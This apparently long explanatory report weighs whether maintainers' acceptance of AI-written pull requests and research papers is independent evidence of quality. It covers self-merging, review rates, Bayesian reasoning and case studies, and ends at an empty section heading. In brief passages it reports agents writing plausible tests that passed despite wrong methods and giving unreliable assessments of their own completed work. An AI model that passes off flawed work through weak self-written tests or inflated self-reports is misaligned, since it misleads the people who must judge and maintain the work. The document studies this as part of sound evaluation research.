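# Acceptance by outside maintainers as a check on AI-generated work

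## How outside projects review and accept work

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Most open-source projects take contributions from strangers, and a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which ones to accept. AI systems now write a sizeable share of these contributions. When maintainers outside an AI developer's control accept such work, their decision may be evidence that the work is good. The strength of this evidence depends on how projects make these decisions.

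### From submission to release

Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site where developers merged an average of 43.2 million proposed changes a month in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). Each project has a repository, which holds the code and the history of every change. Programmers call the original project "upstream" because others copy it. A contributor makes a copy, edits it on a branch (a separate line of work), and saves the edits in steps called commits. The contributor then opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for review and shows the lines added and removed, with a description of their purpose.

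When a contributor opens a pull request, a server usually builds the project with the change and runs automated tests written by earlier contributors. If a test fails, the contributor normally has to fix the problem before a maintainer reviews the code. A pass means only that the change broke nothing the tests cover. A new feature may have no tests unless the contributor writes them, and then the same party has written both the code and its tests.

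After that, a person reads the change. According to *Replicating and Scaling up Qualitative Analysis using Crowdsourcing* (2017), core members usually inspect it, discuss it with the contributor in comments on particular lines, and then either reject it or merge it into the project's main code. They can also ignore it and leave it open, which complicates any count of acceptances because it doesn't show what they thought of the code.

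Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, reconstructed one such exchange. In gh-aw, a project of GitHub's research group, a developer assigned a written task to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. Copilot opened a pull request and worked alone for about 17 minutes. A developer then asked it to change a test prompt so that the prompt appended a random quotation to a new file, and Copilot worked for nearly ten more minutes. A second round of comments, on individual lines, led to another ten minutes of work. The project merged the result a little over six hours after the pull request opened. Because the project and the agent are both GitHub's, the case illustrates the procedure but not acceptance by an outsider. Most exchanges are shorter. Developers sent the agent back to work in 42 percent of 7,581 Copilot pull requests, with a median of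 two rounds among those.

Many projects require at least one maintainer to formally approve a change before anyone can merge it. Users normally receive the change later, when the project publishes a new release, and maintainers can remove it before or after that release. Acceptance, the project's decision to take in the work, is therefore different from adoption, which also requires that the project release the work and that people keep relying on it.

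The merged code may also differ from what the contributor submitted. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, a long-time reviewer for the machine-learning library PyTorch, advises maintainers not to wait for the author when a sound change needs only mechanical corrections, but to take over the pull request, have a coding agent finish it, and merge it. People also finish work that agents submit. Even among merged Copilot pull requests where nobody had sent the agent back to work, Sohail and colleagues found that developers had added their own commits in 38 percent, so a merge credited to an agent can be partly a person's work.

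### What maintainers look for

Maintainers may reject a working change because it doesn't fit the project's design, the next reader would struggle to understand it, or they don't want the feature. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that most defects found in industrial and student code reviews concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, not what the program visibly did.

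Reviewers sometimes rely on knowledge that the change itself does not contain. In one of Farrag's examples, an agent edited documentation in a project called Phoenix. The reviewer replied that users more commonly call a different version of the function, already defined in a file the agent had not touched. That comment would be useful even if everything the agent wrote was accurate. Among 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests, Farrag found that 6.5 percent named an existing item outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the detection method misses many such references.

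Maintainers also have to consider upkeep. Once they merge a patch, they answer bug reports about it and adapt it whenever the code around it changes, and the contributor may never return to help. Once users depend on a feature, removing it breaks their programs. A maintainer reading a stranger's patch is in effect estimating years of future work, and may reasonably turn down correct code that would take more work than it is worth. ezyang recommends that maintainers simply close a pull request they don't like, with a brief explanation, and leave the contributor to find the right approach. A rejection can therefore reflect the maintainers' priorities as much as any fault in the code.

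### Vulnerability reports and formal proofs

Projects accept vulnerability reports as well as code. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and whoever finds one normally reports it privately so that attackers do not learn of it before a fix exists. A good report names the affected versions and includes a proof of concept, a short program or input that triggers the flaw. A maintainer tries to reproduce the effect and then decides whether it crosses a security boundary that the project means to defend. A crash that only the machine's owner can cause may be an ordinary bug, or no bug at all. If the maintainer accepts the report, which means confirming that its claim about the project's code is true, the project releases a fix and publishes a notice, often with a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

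A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean is one such language, and its users maintain a shared library called Mathlib, which takes in new material through pull requests, much as a software project does. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so reviewers, unlike those of ordinary software, have little need to look for errors in the reasoning. They concentrate on the definitions and the statement of the theorem, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. They may also reject a correct proof because the result is not general enough to be useful, is already in the library, or has a name or form that breaks the conventions other proofs rely on.

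### Coding agents and their pull requests

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs tools and can open pull requests with little human help. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model receives a task and outputs a request, such as to read a file or run the tests. A surrounding program carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model, repeating this until the model marks the task complete. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a maintainer gives Copilot a task by assigning it a GitHub issue (a written bug report or task), while Devin, another agent, receives tasks through a chat or web interface.

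These tools spread quickly. Robbes and colleagues examined 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026 and estimated that 22 to 29 percent had adopted a coding agent. In October, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories for files of instructions addressed to agents and collected 5,998 sets of them, about one for every four repositories. For pull requests, the best current figures come from small samples. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found a visible agent mark on 21 percent of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests on GitHub in early November 2026. A second count by Amplifying (2026), at the start of December, found one on 17.8 percent of 1,990. Each count covers only pull requests opened shortly beforehand, so the figures support no estimate more precise than "roughly a fifth". They are also probably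 too low, because users can configure agents to leave no mark. Many maintainers already describe the volume as overwhelming.

### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agent pull requests (those written wholly or mostly by a coding agent) uses a single dataset, AIDev, built by three researchers at Queen's University in Canada. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presented the first version, and *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) presented a larger one. The dataset gives each pull request's title, description, agent, repository, developer, dates and outcome. A curated subset, limited to repositories that many users have starred, adds review comments, the changed lines, linked issues and a timeline of events. The team has since enlarged the dataset again, to about 2.7 million pull requests in the newest release.

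| Version | Work up to | All agent pull requests | Curated subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, 2025 | June 2025 | 456,535 | 7,122 in 856 repositories (500 stars or more) |
| Second paper, 2026 | End of July 2025 | 932,791 | 33,596 in 2,807 repositories (over 100 stars) |
| Release 4, in use in 2026 | November 2025 | About 2.7 million | 71,677 in 6,673 repositories (100 stars or more) |

AIDev identifies agents' work by its labels and does not analyse the code. For the first version, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for branch names beginning with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", for the account name of Devin's bot, and for the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which Claude Code adds to its work. This search is easy to run and probably quite accurate for the work it catches, but it misses a lot. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched the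 commit histories of more than 180 million repositories and found an almost entirely different population from AIDev's. OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but nearly absent from commits. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, and a count based on pull requests missed 79 percent of the Claude Code adopters found in commits. Their work may have entered projects without a pull request, or through one without a recognisable label.

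Pooling data from different agents can also mislead. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report that pull requests with a co-author line in the newest curated subset had a merge rate of 55.6 percent, against 77.5 percent for those without. But the group without the line is mostly Codex, which supplies half of the subset, almost never adds the line, and has a merge rate of 82.9 percent. The other five agents range from 51 to 65 percent. With Codex excluded, the merge rate is 23.7 points higher for requests with the line, instead of 21.8 points lower. It is doubtful that the line itself causes this advantage. Copilot shows a large one, but its pull requests without the line are mostly single-commit drafts, and the difference vanished when Yu and colleagues compared only Copilot requests with several commits, within the same repositories. The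 mix of agents can similarly distort any overall "merge rate for AI code" taken from AIDev.

Comparisons with human work are harder still. *VeeReview* (2026) had to collect its own human-written pull requests from GitHub because AIDev has no comparable set, and 2,194 of the 3,760 agent pull requests it sampled had no eligible human counterpart in the same repository. Filtering for established projects also removes most of the data. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) started with the full set of 932,791 pull requests and ended with 2,802 merged ones in 215 repositories. The projects are also unlikely to be typical. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that a repository that routinely merges agents' work has already adapted its processes to agents.

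AIDev's most serious limit as evidence of outside acceptance is that it does not separate outsiders from insiders. Codex, Claude Code and usually Cursor submit work under the account of the developer who launched them, and Farrag found that this person often belongs to the project. A merge also does not show that anyone looked closely at the work. In the 33,596-request subset, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found a review or comment from an account other than the author's on 39.7 percent of requests, and a formal review on only 24.2 percent. All of the data comes from the agents of 2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

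### Why developers' own tests are not enough

AI developers mostly measure coding ability with automated tests. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, and its successors, an agent receives a real issue from a GitHub project and has to change the code to resolve it. According to Sohail and colleagues, the score depends on whether the changed code passes the tests provided. These scores are easy to produce and compare, but the company that built the system often runs the benchmark too, chooses which results to publish, and has a strong incentive to report a high score.

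A patch can also pass the tests even if it duplicates an existing function or nobody on the project would want to maintain it. In the first AIDev study, Li and colleagues found that popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones, which they interpreted as a gap between benchmark performance and real-world usefulness. Controlled studies have since asked maintainers about this comparison directly. An outside maintainer has to weigh what the tests leave out, and will have to answer the bug reports if that judgement was wrong.

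## Why acceptance might count as evidence

An outside maintainer has less reason than an AI company to be generous about the work of the company's agent. This is the basic case for treating acceptance as evidence of quality, and it depends on five premises:

- The person who accepts the work neither produced it nor gains from its success.
- That person examined it.
- The project's standard tracks quality, so good work has a better chance than bad.
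- Nobody chose the submissions, or the results to report, so as to flatter the outcome.
- The work stays in use after the project takes it in.

If the accepter wrote the work or profits from it, the merge is no better evidence than the submitter's opinion. The clearest case is a self-merge, where the same account opens and merges the pull request, but the accepter may also be the submitter's colleague or an employee of the AI company. A reader of the record can't tell whether such people would have rejected bad work, though they may review carefully and often know the code better than any outsider.

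If nobody examined the work, the merge shows at most that the maintainer trusted the contributor. Past good work may have earned that trust, but it is little evidence about the patch in question, and outsiders often can't tell whether anyone examined the patch. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) models a similar problem at journals that receive more papers than their referees can read. In the model, an approved paper gets the same public stamp whether an expert read it or a quick screening tool passed it.

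A maintainer can also examine a patch closely but judge it by a standard that has little to do with quality. One project may merge anything that passes its tests, and another may refuse all AI-written code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for performance problems, found that projects that had merged at most 40 percent of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33 percent of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90 percent accepted 84 percent. Leniency may explain part of this gap, and easier tasks or better instructions for the agents may explain another part. Either way, merges in different projects are not equally strong evidence.

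Selection can make acceptances misleading even when reviewers are honest and careful. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for review, report the acceptances and never disclose the failures. If reviewers accept one worthless paper in five, a developer who submits ten such papers has an 89 percent chance of at least one acceptance. The remedy is for the developer to publish the number of attempts and say how it chose the projects and tasks.

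The premise about continued use concerns what happens after the decision. If a project soon removes the work, the maintainer probably misjudged it. The evidence on AI-written code is mixed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* followed 854,139 merged lines and compared 88 defensible ways of analysing how soon somebody modified them. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in almost every analysis. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that its lines were modified sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only 3 did after accounting for the tendency of lines in one project to change together.

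Survival is also hard to interpret. A line may last because it is correct or because nobody uses it, and a popular feature may be changed often. Reversals are easier to interpret. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study by Kraishan in which no agent's work needed more follow-up changes than human work within 90 days, although projects reversed Devin's pull requests more often.

### How much an acceptance should change the estimate

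Suppose a share *g* of submissions is good, and a maintainer accepts good submissions at rate *a* and bad ones at rate *b*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that an accepted submission is good:

P(good | accepted) = *g* × *a* / (*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*)

Take 100 submissions, 60 of them good, and reviewers who accept 80 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad. They let in 48 good submissions and 8 bad ones, so an accepted item is good with probability 48/56, or 86 percent. The result changes a lot with the quality of the submissions and with the care of the reviewers:

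| Share of submissions that are good | Reviewers accept (good / bad) | Chance that an accepted item is good |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% / 20% | 86% |
| 10% | 80% / 20% | 31% |
| 60% | 95% / 85% | 63% |
| 10% | 95% / 85% | 11% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a submission is good by *a*/*b*. For the careful reviewers this ratio is 4, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 6. For the lax ones it is about 1.12, so their approval raises the probability only from 60 to 63 percent. If the two rates are equal, acceptance provides no evidence. A high merge rate can therefore be misleading. At the 60 percent base rate, the lax project accepts 91 percent of submissions and the careful one only 56 percent, yet the careful project's merges are much better evidence. A second careful reviewer would multiply the odds by 4 again if they decided independently, but would add no evidence if they only followed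 the first.

In the 10 percent case, the same 60 good submissions arrive with 540 bad ones instead of 40. Reviewers who are as careful as before still accept 48 good submissions, but they now also accept 108 bad ones. For 86 percent of accepted submissions to be good again, reviewers would have to accept only about 1.5 percent of the bad ones instead of 20 percent, while still accepting 48 good ones.

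The relevant base rate is the share of good work in the group the submission came from. If a reader knows that one agent's submissions are mostly good, spam from elsewhere does not make an acceptance of that agent's work less credible. Spam does matter when the reader can't tell contributors apart, or when the volume makes reviewers less careful. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models declining care at a journal or conference. An editor sees a noisy score for each paper and accepts the top 10 percent, and the noise grows with the number of submissions. In simulations, the average quality of accepted papers falls as the venue grows. However, the model assumes the extra noise, which was not measured. Software projects also have no fixed number of places to fill, so an overloaded maintainer can accept less.

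Accepting less also has a drawback, because it makes rejection less informative. In Fourie's example, a journal's experts can read only one paper in four, but judge those without error. If the journal rejects the rest unread, every approved paper is good, but many good papers are rejected. If it runs the rest through a tool that passes 75 percent of good papers and 20 percent of bad ones, it approves some bad papers but rejects fewer good ones. Fourie measures the value of the journal's approval by the gap in average quality between approved and rejected papers. On that measure, rejecting unread papers works better when less than 41 percent of submissions are good, and using the tool works better above that. When 60 percent are good, a rejected paper still has a 53 percent chance of being good if the journal rejects unread papers, compared with 25 percent if it uses the tool. A project that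 ignores most pull requests is in much the same position as the journal that rejects papers unread, so its failure to merge something is very weak evidence that the work is bad, even though its merges may be strong evidence that work is good.

### From submission to reliance

A claim that a project has "taken up" an AI system's work could mean anything from a recent merge to years of daily use. The steps below provide different evidence.

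| Step | What has happened | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The contributor opened a pull request | Only the contributor's own opinion |
| Examined | A maintainer read the change | Perhaps a list of faults, but no verdict |
| Accepted | The project merged it | A maintainer thought it worth having |
| Released | Users received it in a new version | It got through the project's release checks |
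| Used | Other people run it or build on it | Real data and unusual cases test it |
| Relied on a year later | Other work still depends on it | Serious faults have had time to appear, and somebody has kept it working |

Acceptance is the third step, and adoption also requires the steps after it. Evidence further down the table is generally stronger, but it is also older. By the time a project has relied on an agent's code for a year, newer models have usually replaced the one that wrote it.

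Acceptance by a maintainer differs from popularity, endorsement and replication. Stars and downloads show that people noticed or installed something, sometimes only because others had. An endorsement expresses approval, but it takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to maintaining the work. Replication, where somebody repeats the work and checks that the result is the same, can be stronger evidence of correctness than a merge, but it doesn't show that the result is useful to any project.

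### When contributors maintain the result themselves

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes eight efforts to repair, rewrite or speed up scientific software with coding agents. Most of the software is for biology. The people who did the work wrote the case studies, and the report's organisers, who acknowledge that the sample is selective, did not reproduce every result. OpenAI also sells one of the agents involved. The report is still useful because the finished code ended up with such different people.

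FastQC, a program that checks the quality of DNA sequencing data, comes closest to independent acceptance. Philip Ewels used agents to write a version in the programming language Rust that ran three times faster. The original author, Simon Andrews, did not want it to replace the official Java program, though his refusal was not a finding that the Rust version was wrong. Ewels then contributed improvements to the Java code that achieved the same speed-up. These contributions are perhaps the best evidence of quality in the report, because they entered the official program after Andrews had shown that he was willing to refuse work.

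In other cases, the contributors were accepting their own work. One example is MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments the immune system's T cells are likely to encounter. Two of the three contributors had helped create it. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, took turns writing and reviewing a change of nearly 10,000 lines that moved the program to a newer software framework. The team compared the old and new versions on 315 test combinations, found only tiny differences, and released the new version without needing an outsider's approval. The team reports that users switched without trouble.

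The team's decision still has some value as evidence, because owners can be strict judges of work they expect to maintain. One member had abandoned an earlier AI-written attempt in 2025, after about 200 commits, because the tools seemed too immature. When outside maintainers merge a contribution, they normally judge work they didn't do and commit to maintaining it. Contributors who maintain their own code make the same commitment, but nobody independent has checked for mistakes they missed.

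Some programs have no active maintainer to judge a contribution. STAR, a widely used program for matching RNA sequences to a genome, was no longer actively maintained when contributors used agents to rewrite it as rustar-aligner. A consortium called scverse took over the new program before its output closely matched STAR's, and several people from scverse also worked on the rewrite. The consortium's decision was therefore mainly an agreement to take responsibility for the program, not a judgment of finished code. The rewrite eventually agreed with STAR on more than 99.8 percent of 10,000 yeast sequences, but trials in a standard analysis pipeline were a harder test and exposed further faults, including one that doubled the reported average quality of the data.

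Other projects bypassed outside acceptance. The team that rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, kept its version separate because it didn't want to burden the original author with unfamiliar code. HelixForge, which makes synthetic genome data, is proprietary, so outsiders can use it but can't inspect its source. Kuva, a plotting library that its developer expanded with agents, is now part of other people's software, though no existing project had to accept it first. A count of merges would miss all three, including Kuva, the only one with clear signs of outside use.

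### How other checks compare

Automated tests can miss outright errors as well as poor design. While building svb, a data-compression library that also appears in the field report, the agent wrote plausible tests that passed even though its methods were wrong. The developer caught the errors by reading the code. In the bayesm project, the first version of one added method produced predictions that correlated at 0.991 with the original's, but the averages for 11 of 14 coefficients missed the agreed tolerance, and the team had to correct the method. Tests also lose value when submitters can run them and revise their work until it passes. In Fourie's model, if the flaws that a screening tool detects are easy enough to fix, every paper the tool screens passes.

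The developer's own review can draw on far more knowledge of the work, but it is not independent. The agent's review of its own work is not much of a substitute. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues report that agents' assessments of their own work were not reliable evidence that it was complete, and in seven of the eight cases people remained the main judges of success.

Blind peer review adds independence, but its verdicts are noisy. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, so choosing at random would have overturned about three-quarters of acceptances. The committees therefore agreed more than chance would predict,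 but a single acceptance is still weak evidence. A conference reviewer may also have only a few hours for a paper and, unlike a maintainer, doesn't have to look after the work once it is accepted.

Some AI developers have already used this test. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 generated three manuscripts that went through blind review at a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. This result is easier to interpret than an isolated acceptance because the number of submissions is known.

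Kirgis and colleagues, who belong to or worked with a research team called CRUX, tried a different approach, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate. The authors wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8, running in an agent program called OpenClaw, had six days for each question, along with $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and web access. The authors then graded Claude's papers as they would conference submissions, on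 a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

Both papers failed. The one on personality traits received an overall score of 2, and the other received a 1. The agents handled the engineering well: they reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex program, showed many of the same problems, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

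Shadow evaluations involve much closer scrutiny than ordinary peer review, but less independence. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were among the co-authors of the evaluation. In the companion essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team acknowledges that it is known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate AI research, and says it would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in future work. It has released the reviews so that others can check the graders' reasons, and plans to repeat the evaluation with more papers and newer models. The two rejections so far can't establish how often these graders would accept good AI-written research, which is one of the two rates needed to judge how strong their acceptance would be as evidence.

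## Who accepts the work, and how closely they look

Contributors on GitHub often merge their own pull requests, so a merge is not necessarily outside approval. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev and 6,618 human ones. The same account had opened and merged 77.5 percent of the merged agent requests, compared with 57.6 percent of the merged human ones.

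Self-merging is therefore common without AI too. A developer who maintains a project alone has nobody else to ask. The higher figure for agents also depends on which agents are in the data. Codex, which submits under the developer's own account, supplied about two-thirds of the agent requests. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so when a developer gives one of them a task and merges the result, the record shows two different accounts, and a comparison of account names won't count it as a self-merge.

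Yoshioka and colleagues also modelled which requests get merged, and found that the odds for agent requests were about 5,400 times higher when the same account submitted and merged the work. The ratio is probably so large partly because of the definition, since a request that nobody merged may have no merging account to match. It doesn't measure how lenient developers are with their own work. The recommendation that projects using agents consider requiring a third party's approval is still sensible.

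### What happened when developers lost a better model

Some of the best evidence on self-merging comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), although the study was about whether developers complete more work when they have a model with better benchmark scores. Comparing the users of two models can't settle that question, because early adopters may be more skilled, or may save the hardest tasks for the newest model. Hua instead used an interruption that no developer had chosen. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0 percent for Fable 5.

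The study followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. It measured how the first group's merge rate changed when the model disappeared and came back, then subtracted the change in the second group over the same days. This controls for lasting differences between developers and for anything that affected everyone on a particular day. A second analysis covered five ordinary model upgrades, comparing the same developers' pull requests in the week before each release and the week after, using 15,442 requests from 1,208 developers.

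| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within 7 days, with access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within 7 days, after an upgrade | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Requests merged per week, after an upgrade | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |
| Requests with a failed automated check, after an upgrade | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |

None of these changes was statistically significant, although the newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. There was also little room for improvement, because in the week before an upgrade, developers who switched already merged 94.5 percent of their requests within seven days, and most of them had merged every one. The share merged within an hour started at about 77 percent, so it had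 more room to rise, but it didn't change significantly either.

Hua checked who did the merging for 2,019 requests from the suspension analysis. Authors had merged 95 percent of them, and 90 percent had no approval from any other account. The sample included 1,019 requests from people whom GitHub's data labels as having no public tie to the repository. When these requests were merged, the authors had done it themselves 94 percent of the time, against 97 percent for owners, members and collaborators. Hua had expected somebody else to merge the requests from these apparent outsiders.

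GitHub's public data doesn't show private membership of an organisation or the permissions that a project gives its collaborators, which explains how people labelled as outsiders can merge their own pull requests. Merging requires permission, so these people are not outsiders in the sense that matters for independent acceptance.

This makes an ordinary merge rate a poor measure of outside approval. Suppose developers open 100 pull requests and can merge 80 of them without anyone's consent. They merge 76 of those, and other people accept 9 of the remaining 20. The merge rate is 85 percent, although the outsiders accepted only 45 percent of what they judged. If a worse model cut the outsiders' acceptances from 9 to 5, the overall rate would fall only to 81 percent. In Hua's sample the outsiders' share was smaller still, so, as Hua acknowledges, the study could easily have missed a real difference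 in how other people judge the two models' work. The result is good evidence of what developers chose to keep, but weak evidence of what an independent maintainer would have accepted.

Other published acceptance rates have the same weakness. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* that "project maintainers" accepted 83.8 percent of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. A developer who merges their own request may also be a project maintainer, so that description could be accurate even if outsiders decided very few of the requests. To measure outside approval, a study would have to exclude every request whose author could have merged it.

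### How much review leaves a trace

Even a fully independent maintainer may not read the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4 percent of the 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in AIDev's curated subset. Only AI tools had reviewed another 22.7 percent, and the remaining 15.9 percent had some visible human participation.

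The choice of repositories explains much of the apparent neglect of agents' work in those figures. In repositories that also had human-written requests in the data, 28.9 percent of agent requests had no review, compared with 34.5 percent of human ones, and people took part in about 30 percent of both. In the remaining repositories, about 74 percent of agent requests had no review. People participated differently in agent requests, where about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent on human requests.

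A maintainer can read a patch and merge it without writing anything, so a missing review also doesn't prove that nobody looked. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found no comments on 69.8 percent of 7,191 pull requests from AI agents to popular Python projects. Codex opened nearly all of the requests without comments that reached a decision, and 95.7 percent of its requests without comments were merged. Automated measures of complexity, code quality and security did not reliably separate the accepted requests in this group from the rejected ones, so the code itself gives little indication of why maintainers accepted or rejected them.

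Decision times are only weak evidence of how closely anyone looked at the work. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports a median time to a decision of under one hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. A competent reviewer can check a ten-line fix in a few minutes, and a pull request can wait all day without anyone opening it. Codex's short median does make it unlikely that its work usually received prolonged discussion or testing by several people. But we would also expect a short median if developers had examined the work before opening the pull request and then merged it themselves.

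The share of agent pull requests merged with no human review has fallen. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull request histories of 2,860 repositories. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share was about 12 percent, slightly below the roughly 14 percent for human requests. The median time to merge an agent request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours over roughly the same period. Projects also seemed to choose which changes to review. About review by type of change, 69 percent of agent requests that only changed tests had none, compared with 25 percent of bug fixes.

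Scrutiny has improved, but the reviews are not necessarily more independent, because a review by the person who ran the agent counts as human review. The no-review figures below are higher than those for February 2026 because they cover the whole period and give each project equal weight.

| People who took part in the review | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
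| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent requests reviewed by someone other than their author depends on who counts as the author. It is 65.5 percent if the agent is the author and the developer who ran it counts as a reviewer, but 25.4 percent if the agent is a tool and the developer is the author. The share for human requests is 48 percent. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The second is the right one for measuring independent acceptance, because the developer chose the task, wrote the instructions and wants the result to succeed, even if they read every line with care.

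Studies also disagree about how thorough the reviews are. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of agent requests received no review comments, compared with 38 percent of human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on agent requests than on human ones, although projects merged the agents' work faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code. More discussion may mean closer scrutiny, but it may also mean the code needed more correction.

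Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent requests in AIDev. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. This result is consistent with the fall in unreviewed merges, since more requests can receive a review while each regular reviewer writes less.

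Reviewers' own accounts are more reassuring. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests, but they described much the same checks as for human-authored ones. These are self-reports, and a tired maintainer with many open pull requests may check less than they say.

### A maintainer who runs the agent himself

In March 2026, a Perl developer used a bot called koan, running on his personal Claude account, to work on packages he maintains on CPAN, Perl's public archive. According to his report, *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks*, he merged 575 of the bot's pull requests across 20 repositories and published 58 releases. The bot could not merge anything. He says he reviewed every request, asked for missing explanations and rejected wrong approaches.

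The maintainer merged about 27 changes a day. At ten minutes each, that is about four and a half hours of review a day, weekends included, not counting the changes he rejected. This is possible for someone who knows the code well, but it leaves little time for difficult changes. One commenter cited two merged changes as examples of what gets through at that speed. The maintainer replied that he remembered both decisions and stood by them, though one of the changes had broken other people's software and needed a quick fix.

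Some faults appeared only after release. CPAN Testers, which collects test results from many Perl versions and operating systems, recorded 103 failures for one release of the module IPC-Run. The maintainer brought the number to zero five days later. Another module, YAML-Syck, went from 52 failures to none, then had 86 from a different problem, which he also fixed. He argues that the failures exposed gaps in his tests. That may well be right, but his review had missed the problems too.

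As with MHCflurry, an owner was accepting work on his own software. He set up the bot and wanted the project to work, so the merges are not independent acceptance. If the bot used its own account, comparing account names would wrongly classify all 575 merges as independent. The test results after release are better outside evidence because they came from other people's machines.

### An employee of the company that sells the agent

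Suppose a company sells a coding agent and also owns an open-source repository. One employee has the agent write a patch, and a colleague reviews and merges it. Both work for a company that gains when its agent appears successful, so even if the colleague reviewed the patch carefully, the merge is an internal check and shouldn't count as independent acceptance.

Public data often doesn't show this situation. The employee may keep their membership of the company's GitHub organisation private, and the data can then label them an outsider, as it did with many of the contributors in Hua's sample. The repository's owner is visible, so a study could exclude repositories that belong to AI developers. To identify an employee who has permission to merge into somebody else's project, it would also need data on who employed that person at the time.

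### When the reviewer is also an AI

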